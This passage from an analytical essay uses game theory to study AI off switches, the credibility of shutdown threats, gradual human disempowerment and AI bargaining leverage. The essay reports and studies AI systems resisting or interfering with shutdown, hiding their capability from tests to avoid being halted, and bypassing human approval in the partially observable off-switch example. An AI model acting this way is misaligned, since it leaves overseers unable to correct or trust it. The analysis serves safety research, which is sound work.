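If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, deferring is worth 1.6 − 2.2*e*, so the robot defers only if *e* is below about 27%. If the robot were 99% sure that its plan was good, that threshold would be about 1.5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the toddler an off switch.

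They also derived a general formula for a robot whose beliefs follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the next best choice is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

Here π′ is how quickly the human's chance of allowing a plan rises with the plan's value, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains by deferring to someone with good judgement when it is unsure. The second is what it would lose if the human overruled it at random. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) criticised the original assumptions about beliefs and errors as unrealistic and extended the analysis beyond them.

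*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a human who sends the robot information about their preferences. If the human is imperfectly rational, the robot leaves the switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. But designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to do.

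The robot may also know things the human doesn't. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), an AI has code for deleting files on a person's computer. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code is the old or the new kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

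| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always defers, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an overall average of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the AI runs old code without asking and defers only with new code. This best plan bypasses the person half the time, even though the person makes no mistakes and wants the same result as the AI.

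Garber and colleagues proved that an AI can always defer without loss to a person who knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. In between, giving the person more information can make the AI defer less. The person's power in these games therefore depends on knowing something useful that the AI doesn't. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses a related condition from the original paper, that an AI with another way to learn what people want may have less reason to keep its off switch.

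### A switch that nobody presses

The take-or-share game is a better model of an AI with goals of its own. Here A is the AI and B is its operator. Sharing means doing the job as asked, taking means pursuing the AI's own goals at the operator's expense, and punishing means switching the AI off. Suppose the operator has never switched the AI off.

| Version | What the AI does | What the operator would do about misconduct | Record if the operator notices misconduct | Record if the operator doesn't |
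|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | its job | press the switch | no misconduct, no press | no misconduct, no press |
| Redundant | its job | press the switch | no misconduct, no press | no misconduct, no press |
| Empty | misbehaves | leave it running | misconduct, no press | no misconduct, no press |

An off switch restrains an AI only if the threat to use it is credible. The threat is empty if the operator depends on the AI too much to turn it off and the AI knows this. Unless someone notices the AI's misconduct, the record won't show that the threat is empty.

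A long clean record is evidence against frequent misconduct that people could notice. If an AI misbehaved on every task and people noticed 5% of the time, the chance of a clean record would be 36% after 20 tasks and 0.6% after 100. But as before, neither a clean record nor empowerment can distinguish the credible version from the redundant one. An operator who can press the switch at any time has 1 bit of empowerment in all three versions, because they can either leave the AI on or turn it off.

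We have some evidence about which version to expect. *The Veto Variable* discusses the argument that training can make deference stable by rewarding it and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown. If that works, and the AI also has nothing to gain from misconduct, we are in the redundant version. The paper adds that the concern remains if the training doesn't carry over to unfamiliar situations. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) cites experiments in simple environments where some leading language models occasionally interfered with shutdown when they had not finished a task. Given those results, we can't safely assume that every AI is indifferent to being switched off, but they don't show why a particular AI behaves well.

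The threat of shutdown can also deter an AI only if the AI would rather stay on, and such an AI gains from disabling the switch. One aim of *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is an AI that does not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. An AI that behaved well only to avoid such a request would arguably not meet this aim. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) discusses giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off. That AI would have no reason to protect itself from shutdown, but nobody could deter it by threatening to shut it down.

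A threat of shutdown can also have an unwanted effect by giving AIs a reason to hide their ability. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, considers people who would halt an AI if they knew it was highly capable. Let *V* be what continuing is worth to the AI and η the chance that a test would detect it hiding its ability. If highly capable AIs are fairly rare, they all hide their ability whenever the direct loss from hiding it is less than (1 − η)*V*. With *V* = 10 and η = 0.3, they hide it whenever that loss is below 7. People then see only AIs that look weak, and they never halt one. The threat is effective though unplayed, but it leads AIs to hide the information people need. Mohseni points out that an AI with good aims would have the same incentive, so hiding ability is not evidence of bad aims.

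### Work and consent that people could withdraw

Most people will never control an AI's off switch, but they have some influence over the governments and companies that use AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that steady improvements in AI could weaken this influence without any sudden takeover. Economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed human labour and thought, and AI could replace both. The underlying threat, according to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, is that people can "not be around to do the work", as well as strike, rebel or vote.

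In the credible version of the game, let A be a government and B its citizens. A can serve their interests (share) or neglect them (take), and neglected citizens can withdraw their work and consent (punish). Let *h* be what A gets if they withdraw. It starts at 0, because nothing works without people, and rises as AI takes over more of the work. As before, A shares only if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 1/(3 − *h*).

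| What A gets if people withdraw (*h*) | Chance of withdrawal needed for A to share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 67% |
| 1.9 | 91% |
| more than 2 | even certain withdrawal is not enough |

If A is certain that people would withdraw, it keeps sharing until *h* reaches 2. Until then, citizens get 2 every year, nobody strikes, and no law changes. Once *h* passes 2, A neglects citizens. If they would still gain by withdrawing, the first recorded event is a failed strike. If they have also come to depend on AI services that a strike would interrupt, they may not strike at all. Unlike B when it lost touch with lawyers, people here can be as willing to act as ever, but a strike does less harm.

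Mohseni's model limits what people can obtain in this way from an AI that doesn't care about them. The AI would leave them at most a share 1 − θ + γ of all resources, where θ is the fraction of its output that it could produce without people, and γ is the damage people could do to it if cooperation broke down, as a fraction of its full output. If AI makes resources five times as productive, people need a fifth of them to be as well off as before AI. If people could do no damage, they could get this share with θ at 0.7 but not at 0.9. With θ at 0.9, a γ of 0.15 would raise the limit from 0.1 to 0.25, which is enough. But if the AI's output then grew tenfold and people could do only the same absolute damage, γ would fall to 0.015 and the limit to 0.115.

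The model also shows that an AI's dependence on people in general doesn't give each group of people power. If the AI can get the same work from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have if bargaining failed, because the others would replace it. The threat to withdraw their work is effective only if the groups withdraw together. Mohseni assumes, rather than proves, that AI's dependence on people will decline.

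### Would people lose this power quietly?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people would still own capital after their wages disappeared. AI could invest it for them, and governments could tax any income AIs earned. On this view, the convincing versions of the disempowerment argument either require AI that doesn't do what people want or end with a few people holding most of the power, because those who run states and AI companies would see the danger and have few others to coordinate with.

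This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it is less reassuring for people who own little. Property and taxes also depend on a state to enforce them, and the argument is about whether the state would still have a reason to. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state without that reason to one that lives on oil revenue and doesn't need its citizens' labour. It therefore urges governments to pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive.

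*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to respond. But in the example above, A's conduct gives no warning until *h* reaches 2. To get an earlier warning, people would have to measure *h* itself. Mohseni similarly recommends tracking how much of what AI systems need still depends on people.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that the decline would be quiet and thinks attempts at serious revolt are likely. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues neglect collective action, and cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–1812 and the farm riots of the 1830s. He thinks the skilled workers now at risk may be better able to organise. Game theory gives this view some support. A government that will soon be able to ignore its citizens can't credibly promise to keep serving them, so citizens who foresee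 this have a reason to act while a strike still works. The decline would be quiet only if citizens didn't foresee it or couldn't act together.

Even a quiet loss of leverage is not necessarily permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic means of restoring it. It notes that people could keep formal authority even then, but that depending on AI does not necessarily disempower them in this way.

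### Threats held by AI systems

An AI could also get its way because of what it would do if people refused. Suppose people have 4 before AI arrives, an AI could produce 4 without them, and together they could produce 10. If they fail to agree, each is left with 4, so the gain from agreeing is 2. If they split that gain equally, each gets 5. Now suppose that people would lose 3 if they failed to agree, and the AI would lose nothing. People would be left with 1, so the gain from agreeing would be 5, and splitting it equally would give people 3.5 and the AI 6.5. They reach a peaceful agreement, but people end up with less than the 4 they had before AI.

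This is Mohseni's main point about bargaining, which guarantees people only what they would have without a deal. The AI does not have to intend a threat or be ready to attack, because it could reduce what people have by outbidding them for land and energy. If the AI could get what it wanted without taking anything from people, they would keep their 4 and the threat would disappear.

By the removal test, the AI's threat is worth 1.5, the difference between 6.5 and 5. A record of the AI's actions would show only an agreement that both sides accepted. A measure of the AI's power would detect the threat only if it met the same requirements as a measure of B's, such as varying the AI's whole policy and letting people respond. The choice of baseline matters especially here, because the agreement leaves people 1.5 worse off than if they had bargained with an AI that couldn't do harm, but only 0.5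 worse off than they were before AI.

The measures that Heitzig and Potham propose fall short because people in their models don't respond to the AI's policy itself. As with B's threat, an analyst would also need to check whether people are yielding to a bluff, and whether other AIs could do the same harm.
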